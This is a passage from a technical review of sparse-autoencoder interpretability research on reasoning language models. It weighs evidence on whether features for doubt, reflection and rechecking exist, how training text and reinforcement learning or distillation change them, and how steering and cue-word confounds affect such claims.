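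During generation, reconstruction errors also affect later tokens through the text the model writes. He and colleagues measured an added loss of 0.09 on chats, which lowers the probability of the original next token by a geometric average of about 9%. Over 100 tokens, the probability of the original text falls by a factor of about 8,000, so the model will almost certainly write a different trace.

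Two ordinary samples from the same model also diverge, so a different trace isn't necessarily a worse one. The danger is a feedback loop in which an odd word leads to unfamiliar activations, the SAE reconstructs these less accurately, and the next words become odder still. Reasoning models often recheck their work, though, so they might recover from some errors. No published measurement seems to show which effect is stronger over thousands of tokens.

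To measure the effect of SAE reconstructions on generation, a researcher could produce traces for the same problems with and without them. Accuracy, trace length and the share of traces that reach the closing marker would show the overall damage. The researcher can then run both sets of traces through the unmodified model and compare EV in each band. If only one SAE was used, this reproduces the activations it received during generation, apart from rounding. If EV falls faster with depth in the traces generated with reconstructions, the text is drifting towards activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

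The researcher could also add random errors of the same size as the SAE's, which would show whether the direction of the errors matters or only their size. To test deep positions without damage from earlier ones, the researcher could copy the first 8,192 tokens of an ordinary trace and insert reconstructions only after that point. They could then repeat this with the first 1,024 tokens and compare the thousand tokens that follow in each case.

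Some uses of an SAE avoid the problem. *From Outcome to Representation* keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct and adds it back during an intervention. If $\hat{x}'$ is the reconstruction after changing a feature, the model receives

$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x})$$

If no feature is changed, $x'$ equals $x$ and the model behaves normally. Changing a feature's strength by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ times the feature's direction to the original activation, which is the same as steering. The steering experiments of Galichin and colleagues therefore don't pass reconstruction errors on to the model either.

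Steering still changes how long the model reasons. On AIME, the average trace was 12,400 tokens without steering and between 11,100 and 14,700 with it, depending on the feature. Comparing steered and unsteered traces at the same depth would therefore pair different stages of the reasoning, and the traces that reach the deepest bands would come from different problems.

Researchers can't test whether the features alone are enough to run the model if they add the error back. EleutherAI explored an ambitious version of running the model on features alone, in which a language model predicts feature strengths from written descriptions and activations reconstructed from those predictions replace the real ones during generation. Even if the predictions were perfect, the SAE's own reconstruction error would remain.

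In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) point out that inserting reconstructions raises the loss significantly even for SAEs trained with gradients from the language model. They keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the model with low-rank additions to the model's weights. The lower added loss per token should slow the drift in long generations. But the traces would then come from a model adapted to the SAE's errors, and a feature might play a different role there than in the original model.

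## How training text and model change the features found

A feature that is active whenever a chain of thought expresses doubt about a step could represent something the model learned during reasoning training. It could also exist in the base model but rarely be active on the web pages used to train an SAE. Or it could depend on the SAE's random seed, so another training run would produce a different feature. Galichin and colleagues favour the first explanation, concluding that the reasoning features in their SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are absent from base models and emerge only with reasoning training.

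### Fine-tuning an SAE in stages

Galichin and colleagues' evidence comes from stage-wise diffing, which earlier researchers used to study models with hidden, trigger-activated behaviour. Galichin's team fine-tuned their SAE for base Llama-3.1-8B in two separate sequences, changing either the model or the text at each step. One sequence introduced the reasoning traces and then the reasoning model, and the other reversed the order, so both ended with the same model and text.

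At each stage they looked for 46 features from their main SAE that they had checked by hand and linked to uncertainty, exploration or reflection. A feature counted as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any feature in that stage's SAE.

| Model | Text | Fine-tuning steps | Share of the 46 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SlimPajama | 0 | 0% |
| Reasoning | SlimPajama | 1 | 0% |
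| Base | Traces | 1 | 4% |
| Reasoning | Traces (traces introduced first) | 2 | 60% |
| Reasoning | Traces (model introduced first) | 2 | 51% |

In absolute terms, traces alone produced about two of the features, and the two full routes produced about 28 and 23.

The fairest comparison in this design is between the third and fifth rows. Both SAEs had one fine-tuning step on traces, but the share was 4% with the base model and 51% with the reasoning model. The model therefore seems to matter a lot. The text seems to matter a lot too, because the SAE for the reasoning model had none of the features until it was trained on traces.

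However, the SAEs in the last two rows also had twice as much fine-tuning as those in the middle rows. A second fine-tuning step on traces with the base model would show whether more training alone could raise the 4%.

The choice of target features also favours the final stage. The 46 features came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model, with traces as half of its text, and the final stage is the closest match in both model and training text. Researchers could reverse the search by selecting features from an SAE trained on the base model with traces and looking for them in the reasoning model's SAE. If most of those were missing too, this would show that the two models' dictionaries differ, but not that only one model represents doubt or reflection.

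It would also be useful to compare the 46 features with features unrelated to reasoning. The 46 came from a pool of 200 candidates, 78% of which were present at the final stage. That works out to about 83% of the 154 candidates that the researchers could not confidently interpret, compared with 60% of the 46, so appearing at the final stage is not specific to features that look like reasoning. If features for, say, program code followed the same pattern across the stages, the experiment would provide little evidence about reasoning in particular.

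### What a missing match means

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A missing match is harder to interpret. Suppose a feature in the main SAE points along the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors, and the base model's SAE has a separate feature for each. The similarity with each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, so the feature counts as absent even though the three features together can reproduce it exactly. With two vectors, the similarity would be 0.71 and the feature would count as present.

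Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may miss a feature whose direction rotates during fine-tuning. Comparing when features are active would avoid this problem, because two features could match even if they point in different directions. A researcher could run both models on the same traces and look for a base-model feature whose strength rises and falls on the same tokens as the original feature's.

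### Differences between random seeds

Even two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features if their seeds differ. About 30% of features matched in Paulo and Belrose's work on large SAEs, cited by Venhoff and colleagues, and 23% matched in Yeung's tests on GPT-2.

These rates make it likely that even an exact repeat of the original training with a new seed would miss some of the 46 features. They don't give an upper limit for the stage-wise experiment, because they come from other models and because Paulo and Belrose required one-to-one matches, which is stricter than accepting any feature above the threshold.

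The main text of the paper reports no control run that repeats the training with the same reasoning model and the same mixture of chat and traces, changing only the seed. If such a repeat contained about 60% of the 46 features, the final stage would have recovered as many as could be expected. If it contained 95%, fine-tuning would have missed many features that training from scratch finds reliably, and the 4% for the base model might also be too low. Galichin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is why only 60% appeared.

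But seed differences are unlikely to explain the rise from 4% to 51%, because all the fine-tuned SAEs come from the same starting SAE, and any seed mismatch with the main SAE affects every stage.

An average matching rate also hides large differences between features. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, cite earlier findings that a feature's similarity to its best match in another SAE tends to be either high or low, with fewer cases in between. The 46 features might all reappear in another SAE, or most might not, so their matching rate needs to be measured separately.

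Brzozowski and Chung attribute part of the instability to the separate encoder and decoder directions of each feature, which ordinary training lets drift apart. Their method links the two by requiring, for every feature $i$,

$$W_{\text{enc},i} \cdot W_{\text{dec},i} = 1$$

Suppose an activation is three times a feature's decoder direction. If the dot product of the feature's encoder and decoder directions is constrained to 1, the encoder calculates a strength of 3 before adding the bias. If the dot product were 0.2, it would calculate only 0.6. In tests of SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, those with the constraint agreed more closely across seeds throughout training. The result appears only as a curve, without a matching rate, and the tests did not include a reasoning model.

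They also warn that agreement can come from a shared starting point. In separate work, they found that a shared start explained the apparent stability of another SAE design. The two routes in the stage-wise experiment also start from the same SAE, so similar final dictionaries would not count as independent discoveries of the same features.

### Steering base models towards reasoning

A base model may respond to a direction even if its SAE has no feature for that direction. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by having a base model write solutions with occasional help from a reasoning model. At each token, both models predict the next one. If the predictions match, the base model continues. If they differ, the small sentence-level SAE for the reasoning model picks one of 5 to 15 categories, such as applying a formula, and the program adds a vector for that category to the base model's activations.

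The researchers obtained these vectors by running the reasoning model's traces through the base model and finding the positions where the two models' predictions differed. They then trained one vector per category, along with a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token.

They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

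$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{steered}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Recovery depended heavily on how the reasoning model was trained. Some models were trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model when the solutions it writes reach correct answers. Others were trained by distillation, which means fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model.

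| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on traces, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |

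Recovery averaged 76% across all four RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but the twelve results they list for those models average 8.5%. Including QwQ-32B raises the average to 10.7%, which may explain the 11% figure.

The last row of the table shows the pair of models that Galichin and colleagues studied. Steering raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 32.3% to 33.1%, while the reasoning model reached 94.0%. For this pair, the steering experiment provides no evidence that the base model already had what it needed to perform like the reasoning model.

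Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches new ones. The 32B results support this best, because the base model is the same in all three rows. But the researchers note that their method may simply be worse at finding good vectors for distilled models.

The vectors' directions matter, because recovery fell with random vectors of the same size, from about 77% to −28% for the 1.5B RL model and −13% for the 32B one. But the base model still relies on the reasoning model, which selects the moments and categories and whose predictions helped train the vectors. High recovery shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps when something else triggers them, but not that an SAE for the base model would contain a matching feature.

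### Reasoning features from ordinary text

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* gives evidence that an SAE can find useful reasoning features without being trained on traces. For Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, the researchers used SAEs trained on a sample of pretraining text. They compared activations on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning with activations on prompts that asked only for an answer. For each model, they selected five of the features that differed most and amplified them only at the first generated token.

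With a prompt that asked only for the answer, using the five features together raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 7.9% to 60.6% for the smaller model and from 34.5% to 60.0% for the larger one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead was about as effective, giving 59.7% and 61.1%.

This result is about the text used to train the SAE, not how the models learned to reason at length. Both Qwen3 models have a built-in thinking mode, so they had already learned to do this. Pretraining text can also include worked solutions, which resemble a short chain of thought.

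The same researchers raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, from 24.5% to 73.3% by amplifying a single feature. The SAE came from Goodfire, and its training text isn't stated. None of the six models in the main experiments was a base model, so the paper can't show that such a feature exists before post-training.

The Llama feature also differs in role from the 46 features of Galichin and colleagues, which are linked to moments of doubt or reflection within a trace. The Llama feature was most active early in the answer and then faded. Amplifying it changed the most likely first token from something like a number to "Let", which often opens a worked solution. A model could have a feature that starts a worked solution without having one for abandoning an approach halfway through.

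The questions used to select features affect which ones are chosen, even when the text, model and SAE are fixed. The researchers ranked features separately using GSM8K, GPQA and a logic task. Any two of the resulting top-25 lists shared only about 4 to 11 features.

### Where the findings conflict

The results for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled reasoning model are compatible. An SAE for the base model has few features similar to the 46, and Venhoff and colleagues' vectors barely improve the base model's accuracy. Neither result proves that the base model has no representation of doubt, because both the cosine threshold and the vector training can miss one.

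Extending the conclusion to all reasoning models creates the conflict. Galichin and colleagues write in their abstract that the features "are present only in models with reasoning capabilities", but they ran the stage-wise experiment on a distilled model. The steering results suggest that RL models rely much more on what their base models can already do.

Repeating the stage-wise experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B would test whether RL mostly teaches timing. If it does, an SAE trained on the base model with traces should contain far more than 4% of the reasoning features. For the Llama pair, a simpler test would be to add each of the 46 directions to the base model's activations and see whether the model starts to recheck its work.

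### Crosscoders for base and reasoning models

Separately trained SAEs have no shared list of features, so a researcher has to match them afterwards. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several models. The models read the same text, and each feature has a single strength per token but a separate direction for each model:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} x^{(i)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(i)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$$

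Here $x^{(i)}$ is the activation of model $i$. If a feature matters in only one model, its direction for the other shrinks towards zero. With $d_k$ as the direction of feature $k$, the share that belongs to the tuned model is

$$r_k = \frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the models use the feature equally, and 1 means that only the tuned model uses it.

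Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two reasoning models from each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 47,000 maths problems for all four. They trained one model in each pair with RL and the other with supervised fine-tuning on traces from a larger Qwen3 model, a form of distillation. They then trained crosscoders on 200 million tokens of reasoning traces and 200 million tokens of general text.

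Most features had a share near 0.5 with both kinds of training. Fine-tuning on traces produced many features with a share above 0.8, while RL produced few. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a crosscoder on all three models at once and when they repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This fits the steering results, in which distillation seemed to change the base model more than RL did.

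The training method may not be the only cause. Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for fine-tuning and 0.000001 for RL, so the fine-tuned models may have moved further from the base simply because their learning rate was fifty times higher. Some of the new features may also be unrelated to reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after fine-tuning, but was 76.1% after RL. Some of the new features could reflect this loss or the style of the larger model's traces.

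The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look specific to one model, because it grows with the length of each model's direction in the crosscoder. In a simplified case with one feature of constant strength, a penalty coefficient of $\beta$ reduces the feature's contribution in each model by $\beta/2$. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 2$, true contributions of 2 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model become 1 and 0, so the tuned model's share is 1 instead of 0.67. This bias applies to both kinds of training, so it affects the number of model-specific features more than the comparison between RL and fine-tuning.

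Shi and colleagues also followed the features through training by pairing five checkpoints of each model with the base model. The 50 most model-specific features stayed largely the same under fine-tuning, but under RL they changed almost completely between early checkpoints. The researchers take this to mean that RL keeps reorganising the model's features.

Noise in the crosscoders could also explain the turnover. Each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues point out that feature numbers don't correspond between separately trained crosscoders. They don't explain how they matched features across checkpoints. Early in RL, few features differ much from the base model, so small random differences could decide which 50 rank highest. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint with different seeds would show how much of the turnover is noise.

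In their last experiment, Shi and colleagues looked for features behind RL's improvement on general questions. For each of five tasks, they took questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not, then selected features that were more active in the RL model. All five tasks shared 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Amplifying them let the base models answer 12.5% to 56% of these questions correctly.

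These figures are less impressive than they look. The base models started at 0% on the selected questions and the RL models at 100%, so any disturbance that changes their scores must raise the first and lower the second. Random guessing would get 25% right on questions with four options, and several of the gains are close to or below that. Amplifying the same number of random features, and testing on all questions, not just the selected ones, would show whether these particular features matter.

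### The Thinking and NoThinking dictionaries

Cheng and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the text. They compared the 20 features with the highest total activation in each of their two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

In the Thinking SAE, feature 4416 dominated, with an average strength of about 74. It was most active on text that included intermediate calculations and phrases such as "Wait, let's see", and the researchers describe it as a monitor of the reasoning process. In the NoThinking SAE, feature 10770 dominated, with an average strength of about 60. It was most active on LaTeX code, so they describe it as a formatter.

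They conclude that thinking relies on a few intense features and direct answering on a more diffuse set. But both SAEs activate exactly 20 features per token, so they differ in how activation strength is distributed among features. In the Thinking SAE, features 4416 and 8893 account for roughly 70% of the combined average strength of the top 20. A feature with such a high average is probably active on a large share of all tokens. It may represent something present throughout the text, and the examples may show only where it is strongest.

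Features 4416 and 10770 could be the same direction. Both SAEs use activations from the same layer of the same model, and the strongest examples of a very common feature will contain words when the text is a trace and LaTeX when it is a finished solution. Calculating their cosine similarity would take seconds, but Cheng and colleagues do not report trying to match features between the two dictionaries.

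The researchers also found that the dominant features became more dominant on harder problems. Feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems, 96 on medium ones and all 100 on hard ones. But the easy set has only 40 problems, while the hard set has 503. The top 100 activations from a much larger pool are more extreme, which favours the feature with the highest peaks regardless of difficulty. Comparing samples with equal numbers of tokens would remove this effect.

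The kinds of token that activated the top features differed most between Thinking and NoThinking modes on easy problems, where reasoning words such as "therefore" made up 6.1% and 2.9% of those tokens, respectively. The shares were 5.5% and 5.3% on medium problems, and 6.9% and 4.4% on hard ones. The two modes also produce different text, so these shares need to be compared with how often reasoning words occur in each mode's text.

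Suppressing any one of the Thinking SAE's three strongest features made outputs two to five and a half times as long, made them more repetitive, and eliminated 90% to 100% of the boxed final answers. Cheng and colleagues infer that reasoning and formatting depend on shared features. Removing a large component from most activations could also damage the output in general, so removing equally large components in random directions would be a useful control.

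The three OpenMOSS dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would allow a cleaner test of the training text's effect, because they differ only in their training mixture. A researcher could match features between the SlimPajama version and the traces-only version at the same layer, then run both on the same held-out traces. Training a second seed on each mixture would show how many features reappear when the text stays the same. If dictionaries trained on the same text shared 40% of their features and those trained on different texts shared 35%, the text would have made little difference. If those trained on different texts shared only 10%, most of the features that reappear across seeds would depend on the training text.

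## Testing whether a feature tracks reasoning

Many features are more active on reasoning traces than on other text, but they may be responding to the traces' vocabulary rather than to reasoning. In this comparison, a feature that responds only to the word "Wait" would stand out as clearly as one that responds whenever the model rechecks a step, whether or not it writes "Wait". Two research groups studied the same SAE, trained on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and reached nearly opposite conclusions about which kind of feature it contains.

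### How ReasonScore selects features

Galichin and colleagues, who trained that SAE, found their 46 reasoning features with ReasonScore, a method that starts from a list of words. To build the list, they ranked words by how much more frequent they were in R1's traces in OpenThoughts-114k than in reference solutions to the same problems. They filtered out words that are common in books, then chose ten by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They kept "but" although it failed the filter, and counted "but" and "another" only when capitalised.

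They then took 10 million tokens of traces and marked a window around each cue word, from two tokens before it to three after. The score compares a feature's activity inside these windows with its activity everywhere else:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{in}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{in}}}\,H_i^{\,0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{out}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{out}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_i^{\text{out}}$ are the average strengths of feature $i$ inside and outside the windows. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share of the total. The entropy term $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words:

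$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the feature's average strength around word $r$, divided by the sum of its averages for all ten words. $H_i$ is 1 for a feature that is equally strong around every cue word, 0.30 for one that responds equally to two, and 0 for one that responds to a single word. Suppose a feature has 0.5% of the total strength inside the windows and 0.1% outside. Its score is 0.004 if it responds evenly to all ten words, about 0.001 if it responds to two, and −0.001 if it responds to one. The method therefore excludes a pure detector of "wait". It does not exclude a feature for short words that open a sentence, whatever the sentence goes on to do.

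Galichin and colleagues took the top 0.3% of features, 200 in all, and read examples of text that activated each one. They kept a feature if its concept was reliably present when it was active, if it appeared across varied reasoning tasks, and if it raised the probability of words linked to reasoning. The 46 features they kept seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

They also amplified and suppressed features and had GPT-4o describe how the output changed. The results don't always match the labels. Feature 61104 looks like uncertainty in the examples, but GPT-4o put it in a group for elaboration and conceptual depth. Feature 46691 looks like reflection, but GPT-4o grouped it under edge cases and constraints. Both descriptions could be right, because a feature can respond to one thing in the text and cause a different change in the output. A one-word label doesn't distinguish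 between the two.

ReasonScore selects features for their activity near ten cue words, so that activity is not independent evidence about what the 46 selected features represent. It would also miss a rechecking feature that is mostly active where the model rechecks without using any of those words.

At layer 15, 39.5% of the 200 candidate features had a close match, compared with 24% of 100 randomly chosen features. This difference, too, could arise whether the candidates track reasoning or particular words, because the words are the same at every layer.

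### Steering results

To test what the features do, Galichin and colleagues steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500, at twice the feature's maximum strength on traces. Accuracy rose by at least half a point for 9 features, changed little or fell by up to 2 points for 29, and fell by up to 4 points for the other 8. They then tested those 9 on all three benchmarks, along with feature 3942, which shortened the traces.

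Galichin and colleagues list results for seven of these ten. Each score is the share of problems where the majority answer from four attempts is correct, and the last column gives the average output length in thousands of tokens.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Length (AIME, MATH, GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4, 3.9, 7.9 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1, 3.4, 6.7 |
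| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7, 4.1, 8.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0, 4.1, 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1, 4.7, 9.0 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8, 4.2, 8.1 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0, 4.2, 8.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0, 3.6, 7.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7%, means solving 20 problems instead of 16, and four of the seven features gained a single problem. If the problems were independent draws, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 points. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the largest gain is 4 points.

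MATH-500 is large enough to show smaller effects, but Galichin and colleagues chose the features because they did well on it. A single-attempt score of 93% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance alone could easily produce nine gains of half a point among 46 features.

Six of the seven features beat the baseline on all three benchmarks, which seems more persuasive than any single gain. However, they share a baseline, so an unlucky unsteered run would make every feature look good. The three missing features presumably did worse.

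The 2.2% gain and the 20.5% longer traces that the abstract reports together come from different features. Feature 4395 gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 with traces 5% longer. Feature 16778 made the traces 20.5% longer and gained 0.8 points. Feature 61104, which had the largest gain on AIME, shortened the output on all three benchmarks.

Steering can change how the model writes. When Galichin and colleagues asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", the unsteered model spelled out the word once and answered three. The steered model recounted repeatedly, switched between two and three, and then gave the same answer. A feature for doubt could cause this, but so could a feature that makes "Wait" more likely as the next word, because a model that has just written "Wait" will probably go on to recheck something.

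A separate experiment supports the idea that the words matter. Banning the ten cue words from the trace cut accuracy on AIME from 53.3% to 20.0%, while banning ten random words cut it to 48.6%. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 41.9% with the cue words banned and to 48.5% with random words banned. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.6% and 89.4%, respectively. The baseline scores may be too high, because the researchers describe them as single-attempt accuracy but they are identical to the majority scores in the steering table. The gap between cue words and random words doesn't depend on the baseline, and it is large on AIME. It shows that the model reasons better when it can write these words, but not what any feature represents.

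The steering table has no row for random features, so it can't show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) included random-feature controls in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, which tested five models, including Qwen3-8B. They ran each model with and without a chain of thought and recorded the features active at the answer position. Removing the features common to both runs lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing an equal number of other active features at random, even when the two changes were matched in size. Removing the same number of the strongest features had a slightly larger effect than removing the common ones, so it is important to control for feature strength.

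They also found that the overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the effect of removing their common features. When the overlap was above the median, the effect was also above the median only 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Why sparse coding may favour cue words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity itself can push an SAE towards cue words. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

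$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and how the model divides the problem into steps. This vector is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over $n$ other directions. Ma and colleagues assume a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction, and calculate how much of each part remains under an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$.

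The penalty reduces every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a cue of strength 1 keeps 0.9 of it. For the varied part, the theorem gives an upper limit on the average squared strength that survives:

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $b = 1$, this limit is 0.48 when the content varies over 100 dimensions and 0.003 when it varies over 900. The exact averages, from a formula in the proof, are about 0.15 and 0.0004. The total amount of varied content is the same in both cases, so each direction has less of it when there are 900. With 100 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.1, which equals the amount the penalty removes. With 900, the typical strength is 0.033, so a direction remains after the penalty only when it is at least three times as strong as usual.

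Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE that keeps 20 values would retain at most 38% of content spread over 900 dimensions, so the effect is weaker but still present.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the varied content is spread evenly. If a model used a few hundred recurring patterns instead, an SAE could learn a feature for each. The stable direction could also represent something other than a word. If the model represents "I am rechecking a step" along a single direction, the theorem implies that sparse coding will keep that direction too. The result explains how an SAE could learn a feature for "wait" and none for rechecking, but experiments are needed to determine whether this happens. Ma and colleagues present the result as a motivation for their experiments.

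### Inserting cue words and searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues chose candidate features by comparing 1,000 chain-of-thought texts with 1,000 passages from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's maximum strength in each text and ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They tested the top 100. Their experiments covered two reasoning datasets and six models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and four Gemma models.

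For each candidate, they found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as placing three tokens at the start or scattering them through the text, and counted only the one with the largest effect. In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of candidates became more active, with a $d$ of at least 0.2. With 500 passages in each group, an effect of that size is very unlikely to be noise, but it is small. Only 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large effect ($d$ of 0.8 or more).

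The inserted words didn't fully reproduce the activity on reasoning text. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, average strength rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but the median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

The meaning of a positive result is also debatable. If someone inserts "Wait" into a web page, a model might reasonably represent the writer as having second thoughts. A feature for doubt would then respond to the inserted word, just as a feature for the word itself would.

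The remaining features had to pass a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the text on which a feature was most active and guessed what it responded to. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- passages without reasoning that fit the guess, which counted if the feature reached half of its maximum strength on reasoning text
- paraphrases of the original reasoning, which counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum.

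Gemini had ten rounds to revise its attempts before giving a verdict. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to be more active on reasoning, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that used the same phrases, and stay active when the reasoning was reworded. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments met these criteria.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Feature 13167 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct is active on the "I" in "First, I need to", both in a passage planning an answer about AI's capabilities and in one about coring an apple. Others are less convincing. One passage that was counted as free of reasoning begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and its writer then works out how to check them. Some of the paraphrases also change more than the wording. One replaces a first-person attempt at a sum about stickers with a flat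 summary of the method. A feature that tracks planning or doubt could correctly stop activating if the paraphrase removed the planning or doubt.

The test also lacks a positive control. Ma and colleagues don't report running it on features whose meaning is well established, such as one for matrix notation. If those features also failed under ten rounds of attack from a strong language model, the score of 0 out of 248 would reflect the design of the test more than whether the features track reasoning.

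They also ran a small steering study with three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, at a single strength. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% when steering with each feature. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract calls these changes "minimal", which doesn't fit the first two features. A score of 13.6% is well below guessing, so the steering has probably damaged the output in general. The results are therefore little evidence either way about what the features represent.

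### Two verdicts on the same SAE

The SAEs that Ma and colleagues tested include the one Galichin and colleagues trained. Of its candidate features chosen using mathematical traces, 77% responded to inserted words, and 46% responded strongly. For candidates chosen using general questions, the figures were 59% and 25%. Gemini examined 40 of the remaining candidates and rejected them all, 33 with high confidence.

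| | Galichin and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 with the highest ReasonScore | 100 with the largest contrast on each of two datasets |
| Text used to choose them | 10 million tokens of traces | 64 tokens from each text |
| Tests | Reading examples, steering | Inserting words, writing counterexamples |
| Verdict | 46 reasoning features | None found |

These conclusions may be about different features. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of their candidates are among the 46, but there are reasons to expect few. The first 64 tokens make up 0.5% of an average AIME trace, and the model is usually still restating the problem by then, with nothing to recheck. Features that separate these openings from the Pile are more likely to respond to "Okay, so I need to" than to a change of approach 6,000 tokens later.

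The broader result of 0 out of 248 is even less direct evidence about reasoning models, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the only reasoning model of the six. The stage-wise experiment suggests that some features appear only after reasoning training, and tests on the other five models couldn't find those. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they examined features one at a time. If a model represents doubt through several features acting together, each could fail the test. A feature that responds partly to a word and partly to the reasoning would also fail.

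Even so, their criticism applies to ReasonScore, which selects features by their association with ten words. Nobody has shown that the 46 features are active when the model rechecks a step without using those words. The token SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* failed to detect backtracking without cue words, which is a reason for doubt, although those SAEs were for a base model. For now, it seems safer to describe the 46 as features of the language around cue words, and some of these features can change the length of a trace.

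Testing the 46 features properly would take little compute. Ma and colleagues put the full procedure at about three hours on a single A100 GPU for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Using full traces would take longer, but the test would settle whether the two groups really disagree.

### Complete and incomplete solutions

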